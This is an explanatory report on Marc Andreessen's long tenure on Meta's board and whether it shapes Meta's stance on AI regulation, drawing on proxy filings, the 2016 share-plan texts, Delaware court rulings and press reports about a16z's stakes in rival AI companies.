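# Marc Andreessen's Seat on Meta's Board and AI Policy

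## Andreessen, Meta's board and the question of influence

Marc Andreessen is an American software entrepreneur and venture capitalist who has sat on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, since June 2008. He also co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that campaigns against much of the AI regulation that US lawmakers have proposed. Meta has often taken similar positions, which raises the question of whether the board seat is the reason or the two companies would agree anyway.

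At least three explanations fit the agreement between Meta and Andreessen's firm, a16z. Andreessen may have persuaded Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, or learned from him, through the contact that a board seat brings. Each company may have its own commercial reasons to oppose the same laws, in which case they would agree even if Andreessen had never joined the board. Or the agreement may have come first, because Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose Meta's directors and is likely to keep one whose outlook he shares. These explanations mostly predict the same public behaviour, so they can be told apart only where the companies' interests differ. If a16z and Meta took the same position on a bill that helped one of them and hurt the other, the personal tie would explain it better than common interest.

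### How Andreessen joined the board

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded the browser company Netscape, which AOL bought for $4.2 billion, according to *Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen Horowitz's profile of him. His next company, Loudcloud, later became Opsware and sold to Hewlett-Packard for $1.6 billion.

Facebook (2008) announced Andreessen's appointment on 30 June 2008. His seat did not come from an investment by a16z, which did not yet exist; he became a general partner there in July 2009, according to Meta's *Management* page. Venture capitalists often get a board seat as part of the terms of an investment, and two of Facebook's directors at the time came from investment firms, Jim Breyer of Accel Partners and Peter Thiel of Founders Fund. Zuckerberg explained the choice of Andreessen by his experience with fast-growing companies and technology platforms,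 and predicted that he would be "a great mentor to me and our leadership team".

Questions about divided loyalty began at once. Andreessen was then chairman of Ning, a start-up that let people build their own small social networks, and VentureBeat asked how he and Facebook would manage the conflict. Facebook's announcement described Ning as a "complementary platform", which VentureBeat called "pretty vague". So the problem of a director having another business close to Facebook's own predates a16z and long predates the argument over AI.

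### What a director does and owes

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, which oversees the managers who run the business. Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), the board advises management, monitors its performance, chooses the chief executive, and reviews and where appropriate approves significant transactions. It normally meets once a quarter, and more often as needed. Management is responsible for designing products, hiring researchers and lobbying on particular bills.

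Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote in a letter to shareholders that the board had overseen AI strategy during the past year. The letter appears in Meta's *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), the proxy statement filed before the annual shareholder meeting. Kimmitt listed spending on talent, the use of AI in the core business, the development of frontier models (the most capable ones) and the building of infrastructure. His list does not include AI regulation, but the board may well have discussed it, since a letter to shareholders hardly covers the full agenda.

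Meta is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law gives its directors two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to give the decision proper attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own and those of any other business they belong to. A director would breach this duty, for example, by steering a contract to his own firm on terms that are bad for the company, taking an opportunity that belonged to it, or passing on its secrets. Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, which is one reason lawsuits against directors so often focus on loyalty.

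Shareholders enforce these duties in court. In October 2026, union pension funds and other Meta shareholders sued Zuckerberg and the company's directors in Delaware over a plan for new non-voting shares, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*.

Directors usually handle a conflict of interest by recusing themselves, which means they disclose the interest, leave the discussion and do not vote. Under Meta's written policy, an insider needs the consent of the board's audit and privacy committee to make a deal with the company. Meta's lawyers send the committee any deal above $120,000 in which the insider has a material interest. If the insider is on that committee or has ties to a member, the conflicted member must stand aside or a different committee must decide.

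Rules of this kind suit deals, which have parties, a price and a date, much better than they suit policy. Suppose the board discusses whether Meta should keep publishing its AI models, or how the company should respond to a pending state law. a16z has an interest in the answer because the companies it owns stakes in will use those models and be subject to that law, but there is no transaction for a committee to review. The duty of loyalty still applies, and Andreessen could still choose to leave the room, but the written procedure includes no obvious point at which to ask him to.

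### Who holds the votes

Meta has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares, which trade on the Nasdaq, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each and convert to Class A when Zuckerberg sells them. On 1 April 2026, by Meta's count, there were about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares. Class B therefore made up 13.5% of all shares but carried 61% of the votes. Zuckerberg held almost all the Class B shares, which gave him 60.8% of the votes.

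That makes Meta a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, one in which a single person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, but Meta has chosen to have one. Independent directors are those who are not executives and who, in the board's view, have no relationship that would interfere with their judgment. Meta's board counts eleven of the twelve directors nominated in 2026 as independent, including Andreessen.

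At a shareholder meeting, then, nobody can outvote Zuckerberg. On the board, each director has one vote, so Andreessen's formally counts for as much as Zuckerberg's, and the other eleven directors could in principle vote the chairman down. But all twelve stand for election every year, and *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) points out that Zuckerberg can elect every one of them without help. A director who blocked him on something he cared about would need his votes within a year to stay on the board.

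Directors still have some power, and the share plan that provoked the October lawsuit helps show how much. Meta wanted to raise money for its AI building programme, but issuing more Class A shares would have diluted Zuckerberg's control, so it proposed a third class, Class C, with no votes. Because Zuckerberg had a personal interest in the terms, the board gave the matter to a special committee, a temporary group of directors with no such interest. Gerut reported that the talks took months and at times grew contentious, and that the committee's members at one point discussed resigning. Under the final terms, Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his new shares freely, but can sell the rest only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares.

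The shareholder approval that followed was a formality because companies through which Zuckerberg holds shares together had about 56.1% of the votes. They approved the change by written consent on 20 October 2026, and Meta informed the other shareholders in its *Schedule 14C* (2026) that no meeting would take place.

So directors can bargain with Zuckerberg when he needs their approval. He needed it here because he stood on both sides of the deal, and courts scrutinize such deals when no independent group has examined them. A company's position on an AI bill requires no such approval, so Zuckerberg and his managers can decide it themselves, and a director who disagrees can only try to persuade them.

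Any influence Andreessen has on Meta's AI policy must therefore come mostly through advice, information and access, all of which the seat gives him. Directors advise management as part of their job, and Zuckerberg said in 2008 that he wanted Andreessen to mentor him, among other things. Directors receive confidential material before each meeting, so Andreessen can learn of Meta's plans before the public does. Meta also encourages directors to raise questions or concerns with any manager without going through Zuckerberg.

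Influence through these channels can run in either direction. A director who hears every few months how Meta's executives see a proposed law may carry that view back to his own firm, even if he shares no confidential details. Such influence does not strictly require a board seat, since Zuckerberg can take advice from any investor. The seat makes the contact regular and adds legal duties, but it does not give a director control of the company.

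### What each company has at stake in AI rules

Both companies have reasons to care about AI regulation that are unrelated to sharing a director. One of Meta's reasons comes from its release of Llama, a family of open-weight models, beginning in 2023. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that others can download the model, run it on their own machines and retrain it for their own purposes. Llama's licence ruled out some uses, and from the second version on it required the very largest technology companies to ask Meta for permission. But once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, see what users do with them, or stop someone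 from removing the safety training. A law that holds developers responsible for what others do with their models therefore burdens a company that publishes weights more than one that can cut off a customer, which gave Meta a reason to resist such laws.

a16z is in a different business. It raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and takes a share of the profit if those stakes later sell for more. Its partners often join the boards of the companies they back; Andreessen Horowitz lists eleven such boards for Andreessen himself, including that of Applied Intuition, which works on AI for vehicles and other machines. His recent investment announcements include Cognition, the maker of an AI agent that writes software. Many young AI companies build on models that somebody else has trained, and free weights lower their costs. Rules with a fixed cost of compliance also hurt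 a company of twenty people more than one of Meta's size. a16z thus has its own grounds for wanting open models to stay legal and state rules to stay few.

The two sets of interests overlap but are not the same. Meta pays to train a model that it then gives away, while a16z's companies get part of the benefit, and a16z also owns stakes in some of Meta's rivals. Meta's decisions about publishing weights are therefore at least as good a place to look for Andreessen's influence as its opposition to regulation. Giving away an expensive product needs more explanation than opposing a costly law, although Meta also had business reasons for doing so, such as drawing outside developers to its technology.

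### What evidence exists

Three kinds of public evidence bear on the question. The first is Meta's securities filings, especially the yearly proxy statement. Meta faces legal penalties for misleading investors, so its filings are good evidence of who sits on which committee (Andreessen is on risk and strategy), what directors earn and own, and which deals they have an interest in. The filings cover what the disclosure rules require, which does not include the advice a director gave.

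Court records and press investigations reveal more about private conduct, because a lawsuit can force out emails and testimony that nobody meant to publish. But both can leave questions unresolved. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) informed Meta's shareholders of a plan to settle a derivative suit dating from 2018. Shareholders bring such suits on a company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers, and a settlement ends the case without a ruling on who was right. Press reports can come earlier and be even less certain. Stan (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe*, described a Justice Department inquiry into whether a16z's partners sit on the boards of competing AI companies, but the existence of an inquiry does not establish that they do.

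The last kind is the public record of lobbying and political spending. US law requires companies to report their spending on federal lobbying and many political committees to name their donors. These reports, along with the companies' own statements on particular bills, can establish what a16z and Meta each did and when, but their motives have to be inferred.

All this evidence is limited because Meta does not publish its board minutes. Its directors must keep board discussions and materials confidential, and under Meta's guidelines they may not talk to the media about the company without approval from its communications team. The exceptions arise from disputed deals and suspected misconduct. Delaware law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, inspect some of a company's records, and Meta described the bargaining over the Class C shares in its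 October 2026 filing. But if Andreessen told Zuckerberg over dinner, or in a board meeting, what he thought of a California AI bill, the conversation would ordinarily leave no public record.

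## What Meta's filings disclose about the role

Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* of 16 April 2026 covers Andreessen's committee work, pay and shares, and the one purchase from a16z's portfolio that the board considered when it judged him independent.

The filing also shows that Andreessen has served unusually long. Of the twelve nominees, only he and Zuckerberg had served for more than ten years. The next longest-serving, the eBay executive Peggy Alford, joined in 2019, about eleven years after Andreessen. Meta says it nominated Andreessen for his experience as an investor, entrepreneur and technologist. It credits Kimmitt, the lead independent director and a former deputy Treasury secretary, with experience of regulation and public policy. Meta does not present Andreessen as the board's policy expert, but these descriptions are short and formulaic, and he could still offer opinions on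 policy.

### Committee work

Andreessen sits on one committee, Risk & Strategy, which Meta created in June 2025. Charles Songhurst, a technology investor, chairs it. The other members are John Arnold, an investor and philanthropist, and Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship. The committee works with management to review strategic priorities, including technology, product development, partnerships and new lines of business, and advises the full board on balancing growth against risk. It met twice in 2025, while the full board met eight times.

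A decision about whether to keep publishing AI models would fit this remit well, since it concerds both technology and strategy. Compliance with AI rules would fall outside it, because Meta gives oversight of generative AI compliance, and of legal and regulatory compliance generally, to the Audit & Privacy Committee, where Andreessen does not sit. Meta does not mention lobbying or positions on pending bills in its summaries of the committees' duties.

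Andreessen's formal role in regulatory matters used to be larger. Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020) lists him on both of the board's standing committees, one for audit and risk oversight and one for pay, nominations and governance. He also served with two other directors on a special committee that oversaw Facebook's response to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into whether it had complied with an earlier privacy order. The three committees met 34 times in 2019. He still sat on the pay and governance committee in May 2025, according to Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025), a voting guide for institutional investors, but had left it by April 2026. If committee seats were his main way of influencing how Meta deals with regulators, that influence should have shrunk since 2019, while AI legislation became a much bigger issue for the company.

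His departure from those committees also closed a gap in the conflict rules. In 2020 the audit committee reviewed deals between Facebook and its insiders, and the pay and governance committee reviewed those involving audit committee members. Andreessen belonged to both, so any deal of his would have gone to a committee he sat on. Facebook listed no deal that year in which he had a material interest. He could have recused himself if one had come up, but the policy as Facebook described it did not require him to. The current policy provides for recusal, and Andreessen now sits on neither reviewing committee.

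### Pay and shares

Meta paid Andreessen $387,018 for 2025, including $50,000 in cash and $337,018 in stock. He was the lowest-paid outside director. The next lowest, Dropbox chief executive Andrew Houston, received $501,272. Andreessen received less because he irrevocably waived every increase in directors' pay from 2020 onwards. His yearly stock award has a target value of $300,000, compared with $375,000 for the others, and he gets no extra fee for attending more than four meetings.

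Meta does not explain why Andreessen waived the raise. According to the 2020 filing, the board approved it that February on the recommendation of the pay and governance committee, citing a heavier workload and more public scrutiny. Based on the dates Facebook reported for members joining and leaving, the committee appears to have consisted of Andreessen and Peter Thiel at the time. Andreessen may have waived the raise to avoid the charge that he had recommended more money for himself, but this is an inference from the timing.

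Andreessen's shareholding is worth far more than his fees. On 1 April 2026 Meta attributed 261,784 shares to him, with about 0.005% of the votes. A trust he runs with his wife held 48,773 of them, down from 186,435 in 2020, and 480 came from a stock award about to vest. Funds managed by a16z held the other 212,531. Meta counts these as his because he and Ben Horowitz control the funds' general partner and can decide how to vote the shares or when to sell them, but he shares any profit with the funds' other investors.

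Andreessen reported that the a16z funds received 212,531 Meta shares on 4 August 2025 as payment for a company they sold to Meta. His notice appears in financialreports.eu's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Director's Dealing 2025* (2025). Insiders must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when their holdings change, and the SEC's *Form 4* (2025) index page dates his notice to 5 August 2025.

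The notice does not name the company that Meta bought, but the shares very probably came from the sale of WaveForms AI, a voice AI start-up. It is the only 2025 acquisition that Meta connects with a16z in its proxy statement. Meta valued its stock at about $702 a share when it granted directors their 2025 awards. At that price, the funds received roughly $149 million in stock, and they still held every share eight months later. So a16z gains when Meta's stock rises, though the stake is small for a firm of its size.

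### The WaveForms purchase and the independence finding

Each year the pay and governance committee reviews whether Meta's outside directors are independent, and the full board then decides. In 2026 the board considered that Meta had bought WaveForms while a16z owned part of it, and concluded that the purchase did not interfere with Andreessen's independent judgment.

Meta gives its conclusion but not its reasoning. It does not disclose the price, the size of a16z's stake or whether Andreessen took any part in the decision to buy. It disclosed much more about Kimmitt, who works for WilmerHale, a law firm that Meta hires. Meta said that the fees it paid made up less than 4% of the firm's revenue in 2025, that WilmerHale keeps Kimmitt away from Meta's work, and that he has no influence over which lawyers Meta chooses. A shareholder can use these facts to judge whether the board's finding about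 Kimmitt is reasonable, but has no comparable information about Andreessen.

WaveForms is also missing from Meta's list of related-party transactions, which covers deals since the start of 2025 worth more than $120,000 in which an insider had a material interest. The list includes $2.3 billion in payments to the chipmaker Broadcom, whose chief executive sat on Meta's board, and about $187,000 for business flights on an executive's private aircraft. The WaveForms deal apparently sent a16z some $149 million in stock, so its absence looks odd when the list includes an item as small as the flights.

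The omission is not necessarily improper. SEC rules do not treat an insider's interest as material when it comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company, counting all insiders' stakes together. a16z may have owned less than that, or Andreessen's own portion of its stake may have been small enough. Meta presumably concluded that his interest was not material, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing the size of the stake.

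### Earlier purchases from a16z's portfolio

WaveForms was at least the fifth a16z-backed company that Meta bought while Andreessen was a director. Glass Lewis listed four earlier ones: the photo-sharing app Instagram (bought in 2012), the virtual-reality headset maker Oculus (2014, though Glass Lewis gives 2013), the speech-recognition company wit.ai (2015), and Within, which makes a virtual-reality fitness app. Meta completed the Within purchase in February 2023, after the FTC tried to block it.

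Within is the only case where the size of Andreessen's interest is public. Through a16z he held less than 3% of the company, which the deal reportedly valued at about $400 million. His interest could have been worth up to $12 million, a hundred times the $120,000 threshold, while remaining well below the 10% limit. A director can therefore have a lot of money at stake in a purchase that doesn't have to be disclosed as a related-party transaction.

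The list in the 2020 proxy statement goes back only to January 2019, and the one in the 2026 statement only to January 2025. Neither period includes any of these four purchases, so the lists do not show how the company classified them. Andreessen does not appear in either list. The only entry in the 2020 list was the employment of an executive's relative.

The independence reviews cover smaller dealings than the related-party lists do. In 2020 the board considered advertising that OfferUp, an online marketplace in which Andreessen may have been a significant shareholder, bought from Facebook on standard terms, and found no problem with it. In 2026 the board considered advertising purchases by six companies whose executives sat on Meta's board. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange where Andreessen is a director, was not among them. It may still have bought advertising, but the board may have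 seen no reason to mention it because Andreessen is not a Coinbase executive.

Glass Lewis disagreed with the board about Andreessen's independence even before the WaveForms sale. It classified him as "affiliated", its category for non-employee directors whose ties cast doubt on their independence. Its reasons included the series of purchases and his conduct in a dispute over Zuckerberg's voting control, which became public through a lawsuit.

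Much of this disagreement is about how far back to look. The board's explanation for 2026 mentions only the latest purchase, while Glass Lewis considered the whole history. The longer view seems more informative because directors who review deals one year at a time can find no problem with each one and still miss the pattern. But a16z invests in many start-ups and Meta has bought many, so some overlap would have occurred even if Andreessen had never joined the board.

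These dealings bear on AI policy only indirectly. Because his firm sometimes sells companies to Meta, Andreessen has a reason to stay on good terms with Zuckerberg, which could make him a weaker check on the chief executive. This does not mean that Zuckerberg takes his advice about AI laws. If anything, it makes it a little more likely that Zuckerberg influences Andreessen.

### Shareholder votes and proxy advice

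In 2025 Glass Lewis, which advises pension funds and other large investors on how to vote, recommended withholding votes from Andreessen. Its stated reason was that the pay and governance committee, on which he then sat, had not acted on a shareholder proposal to give every share one vote. It did not cite a16z's dealings with Meta as a reason. The proposal had won only 26.3% of the vote in 2024, but Glass Lewis estimated that about 69% of the votes from shareholders other than directors and executives had favoured it. It gave the same advice on the committee's other three members. Its records show that it also advised against Andreessen every year from 2018 to 2021, under vague headings such as "other governance issue".

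Andreessen won re-election easily at the meeting of 27 May 2026. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) reports 4,766,747,193 votes for him and 201,929,893 withheld, or 4.1% of the total. Zuckerberg's shares inflate that result. The 342,307,492 Class B shares at the meeting, nearly all of them his, carried about 3.42 billion votes. Assuming all of those votes went to Andreessen, other shareholders cast about 1.55 billion votes and withheld 13% of them from him.

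The same calculation gives very different results for some of his colleagues:

| Nominee | Committee before the meeting | Votes withheld (millions) | Share of all votes | Share without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Elkann | Pay and governance | 859 | 17.3% | 56% |
| Peggy Alford | Pay and governance (chair) | 678 | 13.6% | 44% |
| Andrew Houston | Pay and governance | 444 | 8.9% | 29% |
| Tony Xu | Pay and governance | 439 | 8.8% | 28% |
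| Dana White | Risk & Strategy | 427 | 8.6% | 28% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | None | 318 | 6.4% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen | Risk & Strategy | 202 | 4.1% | 13% |

For the other five nominees, the share without Class B ranged from 3% to 9%. Elkann, who heads the investment company Exor, kept his seat even though, on this assumption, most of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control went against him. Meta elects directors by plurality, so a nominee in an uncontested election needs only one vote in favour.

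The four members of the pay and governance committee drew the most opposition, which suggests that many investors were protesting the share structure. A proposal to end that structure was on the ballot again in 2026, and about 85% of the votes outside Class B supported it. Attendance probably mattered too, because Elkann and White were the only directors who missed more than a quarter of their meetings in 2025. Andreessen had left the pay and governance committee and had attended enough meetings, so investors may have had less to object to. His 13% is therefore a poor measure of shareholders' views on his ties to a16z, and an even worse one of their views on AI policy.

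According to Glass Lewis, the director with the least support in 2024 received 81.6% of the votes, so shareholders cannot have withheld more than 18.4% from Andreessen.

### What the filings leave out

Meta does not say, in explaining its independence finding, whether Andreessen recused himself from discussion of the WaveForms purchase. The board may not have discussed it, since managers at a company with $201 billion in yearly revenue can probably buy a small start-up without asking the board. The published facts are also consistent with Andreessen having recommended the company to Zuckerberg, or having stayed out of the matter altogether.

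The filings contain little more about AI policy. The 2026 ballot included two shareholder proposals on AI, one for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI and one for a privacy assessment of its chatbots. The board opposed both. Assuming all Class B votes went against them, the proposals won about 33% and 21% of the other votes. None of the ten shareholder proposals that year was about lobbying or Meta's position on AI legislation, so the board did not have to defend its role in either. Meta also reported discussing AI in meetings with large shareholders, but described the topic only as the use of AI in its products and strategy, including risk oversight.

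The most important omission may be a16z's stakes in Meta's AI rivals. Meta's biography of Andreessen names the two other public companies he serves as a director, Coinbase and the business-software company Samsara, but none of the private ones. The independence reviews of 2020 and 2026 cover his investments only in companies that had done business with Meta, such as OfferUp, which bought advertising from Meta, and WaveForms, which Meta acquired. The absence of AI rivals from the 2020 review was unremarkable because Facebook had not yet released Llama. By 2026, Meta was spending heavily to compete with other AI developers, including some in which a16z held stakes.

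A stake in a rival involves no payment to or from Meta, so it does not count as a related-party transaction. Nasdaq's specific tests of independence, which deal mainly with employment, family ties and payments, do not cover it either. The board could still consider such a stake under the general standard of independent judgment. If it did so for Andreessen, it did not mention this in its published explanation. Shareholders who want to know which of Meta's competitors a16z has backed must rely on the firm's announcements, press reports or court records.

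## What court records and press investigations show about conflicts

The most direct evidence of how Andreessen has acted as a director comes from text messages he sent Zuckerberg in early 2016, when his job was to negotiate with Zuckerberg on behalf of Facebook's other shareholders. The messages became public because shareholders sued.

### The 2016 share plan

In 2015 Zuckerberg wanted to start giving away $2 billion to $3 billion of Facebook shares a year. He held 53.8% of the votes, and Facebook's general counsel told him he could donate only about $3 billion to $4 billion in total before losing his majority. The general counsel suggested creating non-voting shares, as Google had. Facebook would give every shareholder two of these Class C shares for each share they owned, so Zuckerberg could part with most of his wealth and keep control. Judge Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery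 set out this history in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2020).

Zuckerberg could win the shareholder vote on his own, so only the board could block him. In August 2015 the board formed a special committee of Andreessen, Erskine Bowles and Susan Desmond-Hellmann. According to Financial Advisor's *Facebook Investors Criticize Andreessen for Conflict of Interest*, Facebook said in a regulatory filing that these three were the directors least beholden to Zuckerberg or least affected financially.

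By Laster's account, Andreessen described at least twelve of the committee's meetings to Zuckerberg, including what each member thought and planned to ask. In February 2016, an hour before a board meeting, he texted Zuckerberg that the new share class would happen and that the committee was only working "around the edges of the big things you want". On a conference call in early March, Zuckerberg argued for the right to take a long leave of absence without giving up control. Andreessen, who was on the call as a committee member, coached him by text, writing "This line of argument is not helping" and later "NOW WE'RE COOKING WITH GAS".

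Bowles objected to letting Zuckerberg keep control while he owned little of the company and worked elsewhere. Financial Advisor reported that Andreessen told Zuckerberg that Bowles was "just massively uncomfortable" with the idea and promised to try "to drag it over the line one more time". When the committee agreed, Andreessen texted "Mission accomplished".

The committee voted for the plan on 13 April 2016, and the full board approved it the next day. The committee had won some concessions, such as an end to Zuckerberg's extra votes if he left Facebook, though a part-time executive job could count as staying. It did not pursue a payment to the other shareholders or a "stapling" rule that would have made him sell a voting share with every non-voting one. Zuckerberg's lawyers had called both terms "non-starters" before the committee first met with its own lawyers. At the shareholder meeting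 that June, more than 70% of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control went against the plan, but it passed with his votes.

By then shareholders had sued. Fortune (2016) reported that the first complaint, filed two days after Facebook announced the plan, accused the committee of failing to bargain hard. Once the plaintiffs obtained the texts, they could argue that one member had been helping the other side. Facebook replied that the committee had run "a thorough and fair process", and a person familiar with the matter told reporters that the company would probably argue the texts were not part of a secret conversation.

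The board's approval was the only point at which someone other than Zuckerberg could have refused, though Fortune (2016), in its December technology newsletter, called the texts "a bit of a sideshow" because Zuckerberg had the votes to do as he liked.

In September 2017, five days before the trial was due to start, Zuckerberg asked the board to drop the plan, and the board agreed, so no court ruled on it. Facebook had spent about $21.8 million pursuing and defending the plan, and it paid the plaintiffs' lawyers another $68.7 million. Zuckerberg sold about $5.6 billion of stock over the next sixteen months and still kept his majority.

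Facebook's lawyers handed over the messages, so there is little doubt that Andreessen wrote them. But the plaintiffs chose which ones to quote, and the full exchange might reflect better on him. He passed on some unwelcome news, including that several senior staff thought the plan was "a big mistake" but did not want to challenge Zuckerberg.

The texts show that Zuckerberg and Andreessen communicated privately during board business and that Zuckerberg sought Andreessen's advice. Before a call with Desmond-Hellmann, for example, Zuckerberg asked Andreessen for "any context" and got a detailed preview. But Andreessen was helping Zuckerberg get something he had already decided he wanted, which fits a director who supports Zuckerberg's aims better than one who sets them. The messages predate Llama by seven years and do not concern AI.

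### Rulings on Andreessen's independence

In 2018 a union pension fund brought a derivative suit to make Zuckerberg, Andreessen and four other directors repay what the abandoned plan had cost. Laster dismissed it in October 2020 without deciding whether any of them had acted wrongly.

The dismissal was about who decides whether a company should sue, which in Delaware is normally the board. A shareholder who sues without first asking the board must give specific reasons to doubt that enough directors could consider the request impartially. Facebook had nine directors when the fund sued, so the fund had to raise that doubt about five of them.

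Laster assumed for the sake of argument that Zuckerberg, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and Andreessen could not be impartial. Citing the texts and Andreessen's "self-professed fealty to Zuckerberg", he treated Andreessen as not independent of Zuckerberg and as having "acted disloyally and in bad faith". He concluded that five of the other six directors could judge the matter fairly, which was enough to end the case. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2021.

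Laster's words are severe, but they are not a finding, because he had to accept the fund's specific allegations as true at that stage. He listed his view of Andreessen among several assumptions in the fund's favour, and Andreessen never had to answer the charge at a trial. The opinion also does not contradict the board's yearly decision to count him as independent under Nasdaq's rules, because that is a general classification and Laster was considering whether Andreessen could judge one particular claim against one particular person.

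Savitt, McLeod and Reddy (2020), in *Delaware Reaffirms Director Independence Principle in Founder-Led Company*, presented the ruling as a victory for the presumption that directors are independent. They are partners at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, the firm that had advised the 2015 committee and then defended its members in this suit. Their description fits the five directors Laster cleared, but not Andreessen, whom Laster assumed to lack independence.

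The fund claimed that Reed Hastings and Peter Thiel were biased because they believed founders should keep control of their companies. Laster answered that a director may sincerely hold such a belief and act on it without being disloyal. By the same reasoning, Andreessen would not have a legal conflict merely because he shared Zuckerberg's dislike of AI regulation, even if Zuckerberg kept him on the board for that reason.

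The fund also argued that Thiel and Kenneth Chenault, who both worked at venture capital firms, depended on Zuckerberg for "deal flow", meaning chances to invest or sell. Laster rejected this because the fund could not name any deals. A plaintiff making the same argument about Andreessen could name several, because Meta has bought companies that a16z had backed, but would still have to show that those deals mattered enough to a16z to sway him.

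### The 2026 share plan

Andreessen was not on the special committee that negotiated Meta's new plan for non-voting shares in 2026. Its members were Robert Kimmitt, Charles Songhurst and Tony Xu, the chief executive of DoorDash. Personal ties remained a problem. According to Gerut, Xu disclosed a friendship with Zuckerberg but said it would not impair his judgment.

This committee seems to have bargained harder. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reported that in August Zuckerberg asked for twenty non-voting shares for every existing one, plus a pay package, and that the committee called the request "excessive". The final ratio was one for one. The committee also got a stapling rule for 80% of Zuckerberg's new shares, the kind of term his lawyers had refused to discuss in 2015. In return, Meta agreed to pay further dividends of Class C shares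 if its stock price reaches targets it calls "extraordinary".

Andreessen's absence is only one possible reason for the better terms. Meta now needed to raise money for AI, and Zuckerberg wanted cash for a wealth tax that California was about to vote on. Everyone involved also knew that the previous plan had collapsed just before a trial.

Two steamfitters' pension funds and two individual shareholders sued anyway on 27 October 2026. They accuse all twelve directors of approving unfair terms, so Andreessen is a defendant even though he was not on the committee. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee's members by threatening to block any new issue of voting shares and to leave California. They say the threat to leave was empty because the tax would cover anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. They also question Xu's independence, noting that he gave at least $2 million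 to a political committee opposing the tax. They want the court to stop the plan before it takes effect on 19 January 2027.

### The privacy suit

Another suit related more directly to regulation because it concerned the board's dealings with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm used personal data that an outside developer had collected from millions of Facebook users without their consent. The FTC found that Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy agreement, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle.

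Shareholders began suing in 2018. They claimed that the directors had ignored repeated warnings that the company was violating the 2012 agreement and had overpaid the FTC to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability. They also accused Andreessen and several others of selling stock while holding inside information. In May 2023 Laster dismissed the insider-trading claim against everyone except Zuckerberg but let the rest of the case proceed, according to The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023). This time he saw reason to doubt that a majority of the relevant directors, many of whom had close ties to Zuckerberg, would confront him. He was judging the board as a group, before any trial.

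The trial opened on 16 July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025), the first witness, former director Jeffrey Zients, testified that the board had told its lawyers to offer the FTC billions of dollars but to reject any agreement that held Zuckerberg personally responsible. Zients defended this by saying that Zuckerberg was essential to the business and that nothing suggested he had taken part in the privacy failures.

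Andreessen was due to testify the next day, but the parties settled that morning or shortly before, which spared him and Zuckerberg from questioning under oath. The terms emerged in November, when Claims Journal (2025) reported that Meta would receive $190 million. The shareholders had sought $7 billion or more. The directors' insurers are covering the payment, and Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* adds that Meta must also strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported in April that the court had approved the deal.

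Zients's testimony is good evidence that Meta's directors can set the company's terms with a regulator, and Andreessen was on the board at the time. But this enforcement case was bound to reach the board because it threatened the company with a large penalty and also threatened its chief executive, while Meta's position on a pending AI bill need not go to the board at all. Zients also spoke of the board as a whole, and what Andreessen himself argued for is unknown.

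### Stakes in Meta's rivals

The lawsuits concern Andreessen's closeness to Zuckerberg, while critics in the press have more often objected that he has too much invested in Meta's competitors.

An early reported conflict concerned cryptocurrency. In 2022 Meta was planning its own products for "web3", a loose term for online services built on blockchains, while a16z was investing billions in the same field. Protos' *Meta board could oust Marc Andreessen over web3 investments, sources* relayed a Business Insider report that these investments could lead to his removal from the board. Chris Dixon, a16z's head of crypto, openly called one of the firm's new investments "an important counterweight to companies like Meta". A16z denied that Andreessen was leaving, and he stayed.

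Criticism over AI followed in December 2023. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, pointed out that a16z had invested in OpenAI, the French model developer Mistral AI and the chatbot maker Character.AI, all of which competed with Meta. Two corporate governance experts, Nell Minow and Charles Elson, told Meyer that directors in this position should give up one of the two roles. Neither Meta nor Andreessen commented.

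The overlap has since grown. Sisco and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz focus of DOJ probe over board directors*, describe a16z as a major investor in SpaceX and a backer of OpenAI. SpaceX now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the social network X, so it competes with Meta in AI and social media, Meta's two main lines of work.

Defenders of such arrangements usually point to disclosure and recusal, which Douglas Chia, a governance scholar at Rutgers, described to Meyer as the normal protocol. Minow doubted that recusal could work for AI, which she said touches "every aspect of operations and strategy". Her objection looks stronger now than in 2023, because a Meta director who left the room whenever AI came up would miss much of what the board discusses. Recusal also can't undo a director's having already read confidential papers, an objection Chia acknowledged some critics would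 raise.

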